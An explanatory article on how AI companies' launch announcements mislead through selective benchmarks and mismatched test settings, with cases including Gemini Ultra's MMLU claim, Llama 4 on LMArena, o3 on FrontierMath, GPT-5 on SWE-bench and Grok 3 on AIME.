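# Selective benchmarks and mismatched comparisons in AI model launch announcements

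## How test settings change a score, and the Gemini Ultra comparison with GPT-4

When an AI company releases a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it usually publishes a table or chart comparing the model's test scores with those of its rivals. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. The company picks the benchmarks, tests its own model, and decides which rival scores to include. Critics mainly object to two practices that can make a model look better than it is, even when every number in the table is accurate. In selective reporting, a company publishes some results and withholds others because of how they came out. In a mismatched comparison, the table shows scores side by side that testers obtained under different conditions.

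People outside AI laboratories also read launch tables. The safety researcher Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), observed that people use the numbers to decide which companies are ahead, and often to choose a model. Journalists republish them. When Google launched its Gemini models in December 2023, Gizmodo's *Gemini is better than anything OpenAI has on deck* reprinted the company's chart and quoted a Google vice president who called Gemini the first model "to outperform human experts". Investors may read them too, and Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing*, pointed out that a chart of Google beating OpenAI could raise Google's share price.

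### The choices behind a score

MMLU, the headline benchmark of 2023, has 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional medicine. Anyone reporting a score on it first has to choose what text the model receives, how many tries it gets, what software marks the answers, and which release of the model to test.

In a 5-shot test, the prompt (the text given to the model) shows five solved examples before the question, and the model normally replies with a letter straight away. A tester can instead ask for a chain of thought (CoT), in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This usually raises scores. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, it advertised 88.7% on MMLU with chain of thought, next to rivals' scores without it. Chan reported that GPT-4o scored 87.2% by the rivals' method, which cuts its lead over Anthropic's Claude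 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4.

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer each time. Pass@1 is a model's score with one attempt at each question. For cons@64, the tester collects 64 answers to each question and grades only the most common one, which filters out stray errors but takes roughly 64 times as much computation.

The harness, the software that runs a test, sets the model's prompts, tools, budgets and retries, as well as what counts as an answer. Most MMLU harnesses, as Lambert explained, take the option that the model rates most likely, but some compare how well the model predicts the full text of each option, and an option such as "none of the above" then skews the choice. In *GPQA-Diamond Benchmark Results*, a post on Google's developer forum years after the first Gemini launch, a user described running a public OpenAI harness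 on later Gemini models, reported scores three to four points below Google's on a science benchmark, and asked what settings Google had used.

The version of the model tested can matter more than the test settings. OpenAI used the name "GPT-4" for a family of models that it kept updating. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, it compared the model with scores that OpenAI had published in March 2023 for the original GPT-4, although OpenAI was by then selling a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. On HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, Opus scored 84.9% and the original GPT-4 scored 67%. Researchers at Microsoft had got 87.8% with GPT-4. Chan read their source code and found that they had used GPT-4 Turbo, without any clever prompting.

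### How Google arrived at 90.04%

Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest of three Gemini models, on 6 December 2023. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) stated that Ultra had scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to outperform human experts on that benchmark. Google's product page compared that score with 89.8% for human experts and 86.4% for GPT-4, OpenAI's best-known model at the time. Both models have since been superseded, but the comparison remains the best-documented example of a mismatch because Google published nearly all the information needed to identify it.

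The details are in the technical report that accompanied the launch, by the Gemini Team (2023), *Gemini*. GPT-4's 86.4% was a 5-shot score that OpenAI had reported. Ultra's 90.04% carried the label CoT@32, and the procedure behind that label runs as follows for each question:

1. The model writes 32 separate chains of thought, each ending in an answer. The chains differ because of the randomness in the sampling.
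2. The testers count the answers and find the commonest.
3. If the agreement on that answer exceeds a preset threshold, the answer stands.
4. If the agreement falls short, the testers set the chains aside and use the answer that the model rates most likely when it replies directly, without reasoning. Engineers call this a greedy answer.

Google tuned the threshold separately for each model on validation data, which are questions set aside for such adjustments. The Gemini Team called the method "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought" and reasoned that when a model's chains contradict one another, using them may lower its accuracy, so the direct answer is safer.

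*Google's Multimodal Challenger*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, rightly warned readers that the comparison was misleading but wrongly described the method as prompting with 32 examples. The 32 in the label is the number of answers sampled per question, not the number of solved examples in the prompt, which is what the 5 in "5-shot" means.

An appendix to the report gives both models' scores with and without the threshold rule. Together with the main table, it yields five pairings.

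| Setting on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch pairing: threshold rule for Ultra, 5-shot for GPT-4 | 90.04% | 86.4% | Ultra by 3.6 |
| 5-shot for both | 83.7% | 86.4% | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Greedy answer for both, without reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| 32 chains of thought for both, no threshold rule | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Threshold rule for both | 90.0% | 87.3% | Ultra by 2.7 |

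GPT-4 leads in three of the four matched settings, once very narrowly. Ultra leads only under the rule that Google devised. GPT-4's baseline score also varies. OpenAI reported 86.4%, while Google got 84.2% in its greedy run, and the appendix doesn't explain the 2.2-point difference.

Why did the rule help Ultra so much and GPT-4 so little? Some arithmetic narrows it down. Call *a* the share of questions on which the chains agree strongly enough to pass the threshold. On those questions the rule returns the majority answer, and on the remaining share, 1 − *a*, it returns the greedy answer. So the rule can differ from greedy answering only where the chains agree, and from plain majority voting only where they disagree:

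- rule minus greedy = *a* × (majority accuracy − greedy accuracy, where chains agree) = 90.0 − 84.0 = 6.0 points
- rule minus majority = (1 − *a*) × (greedy accuracy − majority accuracy, where chains disagree) = 90.0 − 85.0 = 5.0 points

Reasoning therefore added six points to Ultra's overall score on the questions where its chains agreed and subtracted five on the rest, for a net gain of one. The threshold rule kept the gain and avoided the loss by using the greedy answer when the chains disagreed. The five-point loss is large. If the chains had disagreed on a quarter of the questions, the greedy answer would have had to beat the majority vote by 20 percentage points on that quarter. GPT-4's corresponding loss was about zero, since majority voting alone produced its full improvement, from 84.2% to 87.3%.

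The tuning was even-handed in that GPT-4 got its own threshold, and it could hardly lower either model's score. A threshold of zero turns the rule into majority voting, and an unreachably high one turns it into greedy answering, so on the validation data the best threshold always does at least as well as the better of those two methods. The rule helps a model whose reasoning errors are detectable, as Ultra's evidently were.

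Pichai and Hassabis described this procedure to the public as a "new benchmark approach" that let Gemini think more carefully before answering difficult questions, with significant improvements over "just using its first impression". The score did rise by six points, but the gain came from questions on which the chains agreed, presumably the easier ones, because the procedure fell back on the first impression when they disagreed.

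The claim about human experts depended entirely on the rule. The 89.8% figure for experts is an estimate from the benchmark's paper, and Ultra's other scores, between 83.7% and 85.0%, are about five or six points below it. With the rule, Ultra exceeded the estimate by 0.24 points, or about 34 of 14,042 questions. If the questions are a random sample of possible exam questions, the standard error of a score near 90% on a test this long is about 0.25 points, as large as the margin. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sarcastically called it a coincidence at the time that "above 90%" turned out to mean 90.04%.

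Someone who types a question into a chatbot gets one reply, but Ultra's 90.04% score came from a system that produces 32 reasoned answers and compares them, with a direct answer as a fallback. Mowshowitz wondered when companies would offer that as a button. At launch, only a small group could use Ultra at all, because Google planned its general release for the following year.

### The criticism and Google's reply

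Readers of the technical report noticed the mismatch within days. The news site The Decoder wrote that Google had not put the report's full MMLU figures "on the big stage", and that Ultra beat GPT-4 with only the more complex of the two prompting methods in the main table. *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, called the comparison flawed and suggested that people would have let it pass if Google had not also released a staged demonstration video that week.

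Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, answered the critics publicly. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, he pointed out that the technical report includes a like-for-like comparison, in which both models use CoT@32 and Ultra still wins, 90.04% to 87.29%. This is correct, and it refutes the suggestion that Google hid anything. The main table of *Gemini* also lists the 5-shot pair, which Ultra loses, directly under the pair it wins. By the time Google had announced the next generation, Gemini 1.5, the product page had a footnote warning that evaluations of earlier models "use different prompting techniques".

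The launch chart used 86.4% for GPT-4 because OpenAI had published that MMLU score. According to the chart's caption, Google used GPT-4 scores from its own runs only "where reported numbers were missing". Using a rival's published score is a common convention, and it protects a company from accusations that it tested the rival badly. The mismatch widened Ultra's lead modestly, from 2.7 points to 3.6.

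Dean's reply does not answer the more serious objection. The matched pair he cited is the only one in which Ultra leads. A reader who saw only the headline would conclude that Ultra had more knowledge of 57 subjects than GPT-4, and would not learn that the order reversed under the standard 5-shot setting, which was used for most of the other models in Google's table. A footnote about prompting techniques does not convey this reversal. Testing both models in the setting Google chose for Ultra would have left the headline nearly intact, so the choice of setting affected the headline more than the mismatch did.

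As on MMLU, the two models' test settings differed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the technical report's table, Ultra's score (94.4%) uses the majority answer from 32 attempts, while GPT-4's (92.0%) uses five examples and chain of thought after extra training. On MMMU, which asks college-level questions about images, the technical report claimed a larger lead for Ultra than the launch post did. The report's introduction claims a lead of more than five points, based on a 32-answer majority score of 62.4% against 56.8% for GPT-4's image-reading version. The launch post used Ultra's score from a single attempt (pass@1), 59.4%, which makes the lead 2.6 points. Soon after the launch, patrickvonplaten's thread *Gemini vs. GPT4*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed only the text benchmarks with comparable settings. Ultra led by 0.3 points on competition mathematics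 and by 0.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. It trailed on MMLU and, by a wide margin, on the common-sense test HellaSwag.

On 12 December, six days after the launch, OpenAI's partner Microsoft responded with *Steering at the Frontier* (2023), which reported that GPT-4 could also pass 90% on MMLU with elaborate enough prompting. Microsoft started with Medprompt, a method it had developed for medical questions, which combines the answers from several calls to the model. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft then added simpler prompts and a policy for choosing between the simple and the elaborate answers, and acknowledged that Google had used a related method. This raised the score to 90.10%, ahead of Ultra by 0.06 points, or about eight questions.

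Lambert dismissed both charts, arguing that Microsoft could not know what Ultra would score with Medprompt because it had no access to Ultra, and that without a fair comparison "the numbers are marketing, not science". This criticism of Microsoft is indisputable. Lambert made the same charge against Google, but that goes too far, because Google did run GPT-4 through its own procedure and published the result. The exchange shows that a lead of a few points meant little in late 2023. In under a week, two companies had each found a procedure that put its favoured model on top, and GPT-4's published scores ranged from 84.2% to 90.10%, a wider spread than any gap between the two models.

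Chan points out that exaggerated claims need not come from deliberate deception, since it is hard to know how well a model performs. Chan adds that the specific claims in launch announcements are almost always correct, even where the headline misleads. The Gemini case fits that description closely.

### The Carnegie Mellon re-test of Gemini Pro

Outsiders could not check Ultra, but Google opened the middle-sized model, Gemini Pro, to developers on 13 December. Within a week, Akter, Yu and colleagues (2023), a group mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, published results in *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*. They sent the same prompts to Gemini Pro and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, took a single answer per question, and marked all the models by the same rules. Google had presented Pro as stronger than GPT-3.5, but in the re-test it scored slightly below GPT-3.5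 Turbo on every benchmark.

| Benchmark | Google: Gemini Pro | Google: GPT-3.5 | Akter and colleagues: Gemini Pro | Akter and colleagues: GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 5-shot | 71.8 | 70 | 64.1 | 67.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 75.0 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 71.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.5 | 57.1 | 69.7 | 74.6 |
| HumanEval | 67.7 | 48.1 | 52.4 | 65.9 |

The starkest example is the GSM8K row of Google's table, which shows Pro almost 30 points ahead of GPT-3.5. Pro's score comes from a majority vote over 32 answers, while GPT-3.5's is a plain 5-shot score. When both models got one attempt with the same chain-of-thought prompt, Pro was five points behind. OpenAI's updates to GPT-3.5 in the meantime may also account for part of the change.

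On MMLU, part of Pro's shortfall came from Google's content filter, which blocked some questions. Akter and colleagues counted every blocked question as a wrong answer. Pro responded to only 28% of the questions on human sexuality and 85% of those on moral scenarios, but to more than 95% in most other subjects. Scoring blocked questions as wrong makes sense for measuring how often a customer gets a correct answer, but not for measuring what the model knows. The filter cannot account for the whole 7.7-point gap between Google's 5-shot score and the re-test. Even if it had blocked 5% of the questions in each of the other 55 subjects, and Pro would have got every blocked question right, the loss would be a little over six points with all subjects weighted equally.

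Another cause was that Pro picked option D far too often, which the researchers took as a sign that Google had done little training on multiple-choice formats. The marking also contributed, because their harness read the first character of each reply as the answer and marked anything else wrong. The two teams may also have tested different versions of Gemini Pro. A later version of *Gemini* labels its HumanEval scores as coming from the "post-trained" model that Google offered to developers, but does not label its MMLU scores this way. This suggests, but does not prove, that Google took the MMLU scores from an earlier stage of the model than the one the public could use.

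With chain of thought, the two sets of figures are even further apart. The Decoder, in *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study*, compared Google's 79.13% with the re-test's 60.6% and called the differences significant and unexplained. But the scores came from different test settings. Google used eight chains per question and the threshold rule. Akter and colleagues used one chain because of the cost of repeated sampling, and entered "C" whenever they could not extract an answer.

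The re-test's absolute scores also call for some caution. GPT-4 Turbo scored 80.5% on MMLU in the re-test, but OpenAI later published 86.5% for that model, so the Carnegie Mellon harness seems to have produced low scores for more than one company's product. The re-test's ranking of the models is better evidence, since every model was tested under the same conditions. Akter and colleagues also put their code and the models' answers online. Google had released neither its exact settings nor Gemini's answers, so outsiders could not trace the rest of the gap.

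## Llama 4 on LMArena and the testing of versions that were not released

When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it included a score from LMArena, a website where visitors vote on models' answers. Meta disclosed in the announcement that the score came from a version it did not release to the public. Google may also have taken some of Gemini Pro's launch scores from an unreleased version, but nobody has established that it did.

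### How LMArena turns votes into a rating

A visitor to LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and votes for the better one. Each contest is called a "battle". LMArena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and in its first two years visitors compared more than 400 models in tens of millions of battles.

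The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who meet in pairs. Every AI model gets a rating *R*, and the ratings determine the chance that one model beats another:

- chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400))

A program then finds the ratings that make the votes cast most probable. Only differences between ratings matter. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins 64% of their battles, and one with an 11-point lead wins 51.6%. The scale resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, so companies often call the result an Elo score.

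The ratings have sampling error. After *n* battles against well-matched opponents, ignoring ties, the standard error of a model's rating is about 347/√*n* points, which is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000.

A rating measures how often people prefer a model's answers, not how often the answers are right. Voters tend to like long, neatly formatted replies. LMArena therefore also offers a ranking with "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting sway voters and subtracts that effect.

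### The 1417 score

Meta announced two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025. Both had open weights, so anyone could download and run them. In *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta praised Maverick's ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". The score put Maverick second, above OpenAI's GPT-4o and just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

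People who tried Maverick elsewhere found that it behaved quite differently from the model on LMArena, even with Meta's recommended settings. The models differed because Meta had entered an unreleased version "optimized for conversationality", which researchers discovered in its documentation, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025). Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), called this "sneaky" and the results fake. The votes were genuine and Meta labelled the version in the same sentence as the score, so "fake" is too strong. But Meta offered the score as evidence of what Maverick delivered for its price, and customers could not get the version that had been tested. The blogger Simon Willison, who had been impressed by the second place and had not noticed the label, told The Verge that the score was "completely worthless to me".

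LMArena responded within three days. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the battles, promised to test the downloadable version, and announced a change to its rules.

It is less clear whether Meta broke the existing rules. The Verge reported that they did not explicitly forbid what Meta did, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* likewise found no specific ban on customised versions. However, the site's rules, which LMSYS (2024), the group then running it, had updated in May 2024, limited the public leaderboard to models that outsiders could use. Companies could test unreleased models under anonymous labels but would receive the results privately. It is hard to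 see how the experimental Maverick qualified for a public ranking, unless one of Meta's own apps was running it. LMArena bears some responsibility for listing it.

The battle records showed that voters had rewarded the experimental version's style. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control switched on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable Maverick was in 32nd place by 12 April. The drop in rank makes the difference look larger than it was, because many models' scores are within a few points of one another. The Decoder also pointed out that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic.

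### Meta's reply and LeCun's remark

Meta spokesperson Ashley Gabriel told The Verge that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and confirmed that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". Gabriel did not explain why Meta had based a launch claim on a model it was not releasing.

Meta also faced a rumour that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this, saying "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He said users saw uneven quality because hosting services had not yet set the models up properly. There is some evidence that the models were not the only cause of early low scores. The Decoder reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had been rejecting multiple-choice answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Once the firm accepted them, Scout's overall score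 rose from 36 to 43 and Maverick's from 49 to 50. But faulty hosting cannot explain the LMArena result, because Meta had deliberately entered a different model there.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reported his explanation that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If that is right, the practice went beyond LMArena. But LeCun did not lead the Llama 4 team, by his own account had almost no involvement in Meta's language models after the first Llama, and was leaving after open disagreements with the company. His remark is good evidence that people inside Meta regarded the launch scores as misleading. It is weaker evidence about which other scores were affected, and it does not bear on the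 allegation that Meta trained Llama 4 on test questions.

### The audit of private testing

Later in April 2025, Shivalika Singh and colleagues from the AI company Cohere and several universities and institutes published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They analysed 2 million LMArena battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the anonymous models in them to their makers. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before the Llama 4 launch and Google had tested 10, while the start-up Reka had tested one and academic laboratories none. Including variants on LMArena's separate leaderboard for image understanding brought Meta's total to 43.

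Testing 27 variants gave Meta many chances to find a high-scoring one, but Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores and so could not tell how Meta chose among them. The abstract of the paper's later conference version describes a provider testing 27 variants "before making one model public at the second position". For Llama 4, Meta published the score but not the model that received it.

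Cohere competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses that the study began after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few battles. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied any favouritism. It said that every provider could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that Cohere had tested nine unreleased models since January, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Some of those nine were part of the audit. LMArena's policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, as LMArena pointed out, but the May 2024 text did not mention testing many variants of one model at once. LMArena said it would state this explicitly in future.

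To measure how much a lab could gain from private testing, the researchers entered two pairs of Cohere models on LMArena in March 2025. The models in one pair were exact copies of each other, but the researchers did not tell LMArena this. The other pair were two late candidates for the same release, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks.

| Models entered | Lower rating | Higher rating | Gap | Other models ranked in between |
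|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B | 1052 (±21/22) | 1069 (±19/23) | 17 | 4 |
| Two variants of Aya Vision 32B | 1059 (±18/23) | 1097 (±29/25) | 38 | 9 |

LMArena objected that the gap between the identical copies is ordinary noise because their error ranges overlap, and the gap is indeed noise. If these are the usual 95% ranges, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, and two measurements of the same model will differ by 12 points on average. But Singh and colleagues' argument depends on this noise, because a company that may choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher. The 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. It is 2.2 times its standard error, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 35 tries.

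### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests *N* equally good variants, and each measured rating equals the true rating plus a normally distributed random error with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. The top scorer is usually a variant whose error was positive.

With two variants, the higher rating equals the average of the two ratings plus half the distance between them. That average is unbiased, and the distance has a mean of 2*s*/√π, or 1.13*s*, so the higher rating exceeds the true one by 0.56*s* on average. The excess grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly, reaching 1.54*s* for 10, 2.00*s* for 27 and 2.25*s* for 50.

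If a company tests ten variants that each have a true rating of 1300, and each receives 1,200 votes, the standard error is about 10 points and the highest of the ten ratings will be about 1315 on average. If the company then releases that variant and visitors cast another 1,200 votes on it, its combined rating will fall to about 1308, because the new votes played no part in the selection and centre on 1300. After 10,800 new votes in total, 1.5 points of the excess will remain.

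LMArena made the same point in its defence. It calculated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect fades to zero as fresh votes arrive. The formula above gives a similar figure of about 14 points (2.25 × 6.3) before any fresh votes. LMArena is right that the advantage from luck is small and temporary, but it can last through launch week, when most people look at the score.

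Singh and colleagues' simulations produced much larger gains. The first showed a gain of about 100 points from ten variants. LMArena replied that the researchers had drawn the scores from a bell curve with an arbitrarily chosen width, and that this width determined the result. In a revised version, the researchers simulated battles, fitted ratings to them, and found a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although the paper's summary of findings still gives the older figure. A 50-point gain from 20 variants requires ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points, four times the sampling error at 3,000 votes, so most of the gain must come from real differences between the variants.

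### Luck and the voters' taste

If the variants' true ratings differ, fresh votes will remove only part of the top variant's lead. Let *t* be the standard deviation of those true ratings. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *t*²), and the highest of ten will exceed the family's average by 1.54 times that amount. A share *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of this lead is luck, and the rest reflects real voter preference. With *s* = 10 and *t* = 20, the lead is about 34 points, of which fresh votes will eventually remove about 7.

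LMArena does not regard that lasting part as a distortion. It says the site helps companies find their best models, "and that is a good thing". This defence is reasonable when the company releases the winning model and readers take the rating as a measure of popularity, but Meta did not release the winning model. A company that can test 27 styles is also more likely to find one that voters like than a company that tests one, even if its underlying technology is no better.

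LMArena has also argued that about 70% of each month's prompts are new, so no model can prepare for them, however many variants its maker tests. New prompts prevent a model from memorising answers, but its maker can still learn that voters enjoy long, cheerful, well-formatted replies, a preference that holds across prompts.

Testing on the site also gives companies conversations they can train on. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of LMArena data and found relative gains of up to 112% in win rate. They measured this on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts, with a language model grading the answers. LMArena fairly objected that this was not a gain in the live vote. The paper's conference abstract now names ArenaHard, while the earlier one referred more loosely to "the arena distribution".

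In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) thought that LMArena's initial response had skipped the most interesting point, which was that developers could pick their best-scoring variant and leave the other scores unpublished. Willison asked for a footnote beside each leading model listing how many variants its developer had tested and their scores. Readers could use these figures to estimate how much a rating owed to luck and to testing many variants.

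### What LMArena changed

Singh and colleagues asked for changes to LMArena's rules on private testing, the retirement of old models, and how often each model appears in battles. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, shows that LMArena adopted some of these changes.

| Demand by Singh and colleagues | Rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all variants, with no right to retract them | Not adopted. The company receives the results privately and may withdraw a variant during testing |
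| Set a public limit on private variants per company | Not adopted. Companies may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Retire models evenhandedly and disclose which ones | Partly adopted. A public list names all retired models |
| Choose battles according to which ratings are still uncertain | Partly adopted. Chances are "typically uniform", with more battles for new and leading models |

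To account for luck in the scores, LMArena had proposed that if a company tested more than ten variants in parallel, the score would be marked as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. The rule it adopted is broader but vaguer. Since 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that its maker tested anonymously before release, however few the variants, carries a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes.

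The rules also now cover what Meta did. A company can get a preliminary score shortly before release only if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes the entry until it can test the model again. This prevents a repeat of what Meta did, provided that someone notices the difference. The same rules let a company choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question, so the company can still do some tuning for the voters even with an identical model. Another, undated text of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lacks the sentence permitting this.

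LMArena seems to have become more open with its data and then partly reversed course. In an earlier revision of its rules, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, it promised to share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that outsiders could reproduce it. The April 2026 rules mention releasing only "a fraction of the data".

### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

Launch scores on benchmarks that don't use human votes can also come from unreleased versions. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, and reported that it had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The research institute Epoch AI had built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding. No other model had passed 2% at the time. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and when Epoch AI tested the released model within days, it scored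 about 10%.

Epoch AI suggested several possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a more powerful harness or more computing time per question, and it had tested on an earlier edition of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December preview on its own puzzles, reported that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and product use. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released version for speed and practical use, so its benchmark results might differ from the preview's.

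Computing time probably explains most of the gap. OpenAI's December chart showed two results for o3 on FrontierMath, and the 25% came from the setting that used far more computation. The lower result was close to what Epoch AI measured in April, even though both the model and the problem set had changed by then.

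## Which results are shown and which are left out

OpenAI's o3 chart showed both FrontierMath results, but other launch tables have lacked the number readers needed for a fair comparison. A company can leave out a whole benchmark, some of its tasks, a strong rival, or a rival's better score. Outsiders can rarely tell whether an omission is selective reporting, because they seldom learn why the company made it.

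### Missing benchmarks and missing rivals

A missing benchmark is the hardest omission to document, because a launch table looks the same whether the company never ran the test or ran it and disliked the score. Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues (2026) complain in *GardenBench* that developers publish the benchmarks on which their models do well and withhold weaker results. Their example is the gap between Google's MMLU score for Gemini Pro and the Carnegie Mellon re-test, but that gap has more to do with test settings than with withheld results. The private variants on LMArena are better evidence that companies hold unpublished scores.

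Readers can see which results a company puts first more easily than which it leaves out. The opening of OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) advertised a score of 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, in which a model uses software tools to handle customer service requests. GPT-5 beat o3 by 38.5 points on that part but by only 0.9 points on the retail part, and it scored 2.2 points below o3 on the airline part. Its average lead across the three parts was 12.4 points. OpenAI published all three scores, but the retail and airline scores appear only in the detailed tables at the end.

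The same announcement called GPT-5 state of the art on key coding benchmarks, but all eight columns in its detailed tables show results for OpenAI models. To check the claim against Anthropic's or Google's models, readers had to find those models' scores elsewhere.

Nobody seems to have counted how often launch tables leave out the strongest competitor, but *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined a similar problem in research articles that used machine learning to solve equations describing fluids. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 had compared their method with a weak baseline, meaning one that was too easy to beat. A company launching a product has at least as much reason as a researcher to choose a weak baseline.

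### The 23 missing SWE-bench tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from public software projects. The model has to change the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. In August 2025, OpenAI reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5, based on 477 of the 500 problems. It gave slightly different reasons for leaving out the other 23. In a chart caption, it wrote that their solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure", while in a footnote listing all 23, it wrote that they could not run there at all.

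GPT-5 solved about 357 of the 477 tasks. It would have scored 71.5% on the full benchmark if it had failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 76.1% if it had solved them all. If the omitted tasks were about as hard as the rest, including them would have left the score about the same.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calls leaving out tasks that will not run "fairly common". Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Epoch AI itself uses 484. Epoch AI used published results for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, to estimate the effect of its own 16 exclusions, and found that the score changed from 59.9% to 59.8%. OpenAI excluded more tasks and GPT-5 is a stronger model, so the effect on its score would not be exactly the same, but this result suggests it is small. OpenAI also has a good reason for its exclusions, since a task whose correct solution fails the tests on a company's computers measures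 a fault in the computers rather than the model's ability.

OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 tasks, so comparing its score on 477 with a rival's score on all 500 can mislead readers. Because OpenAI named the omitted tasks, anyone with a rival's task-by-task results could remove the same 23. Anthropic fixed the broken tasks for its later releases and used all 500, so leaving them out was avoidable.

Larger exclusions can change scores substantially. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used AI agents to search benchmarks for faulty tasks. On five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, removing every task flagged as faulty raised models' scores by an average of 10.5%. A company could gain a lead by removing tasks for its own model and copying its rivals' scores from the original version, even if every task it removed was broken.

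### Grok 3 and the missing o3-mini score

In February 2025, xAI launched Grok 3 and a smaller model, Grok 3 mini. *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition released only a week earlier. The text labelled this a cons@64 score, meaning that the model answered each question 64 times and its most common answer was graded. xAI's chart compared its models with o3-mini-high, OpenAI's small reasoning model at its highest effort setting, but showed only that model's pass@1 score, which measures accuracy on a single attempt, and left out its cons@64 score. The newsletter Data Phoenix compiled the figures.

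| Model | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | not shown |

OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored higher than xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini when each model had one attempt, but lower than both when only xAI's models used voting. Voting added 16 points to Grok 3's score and almost nine to Grok 3 mini's. A gain of seven points would have tied o3-mini-high with Grok 3 for first place. The single-attempt (pass@1) ranking is also uncertain, because AIME has only 30 questions a year, each worth 3.3 points, and o3-mini-high led Grok 3 mini by less than one and a half questions.

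OpenAI employees objected publicly. One of them, Boris Power, called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model" but said there was no need to oversell it. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, answered that the criticism was "completely wrong" and that "we just used the same method you guys used". OpenAI had published a chart mixing the two kinds of score. But Data Phoenix pointed out that OpenAI had used the vote for its older model's score, o1's, to show that the new o3-mini-high could beat it with a single attempt. That mismatch disadvantaged the model being launched, whereas xAI's favoured its new models.

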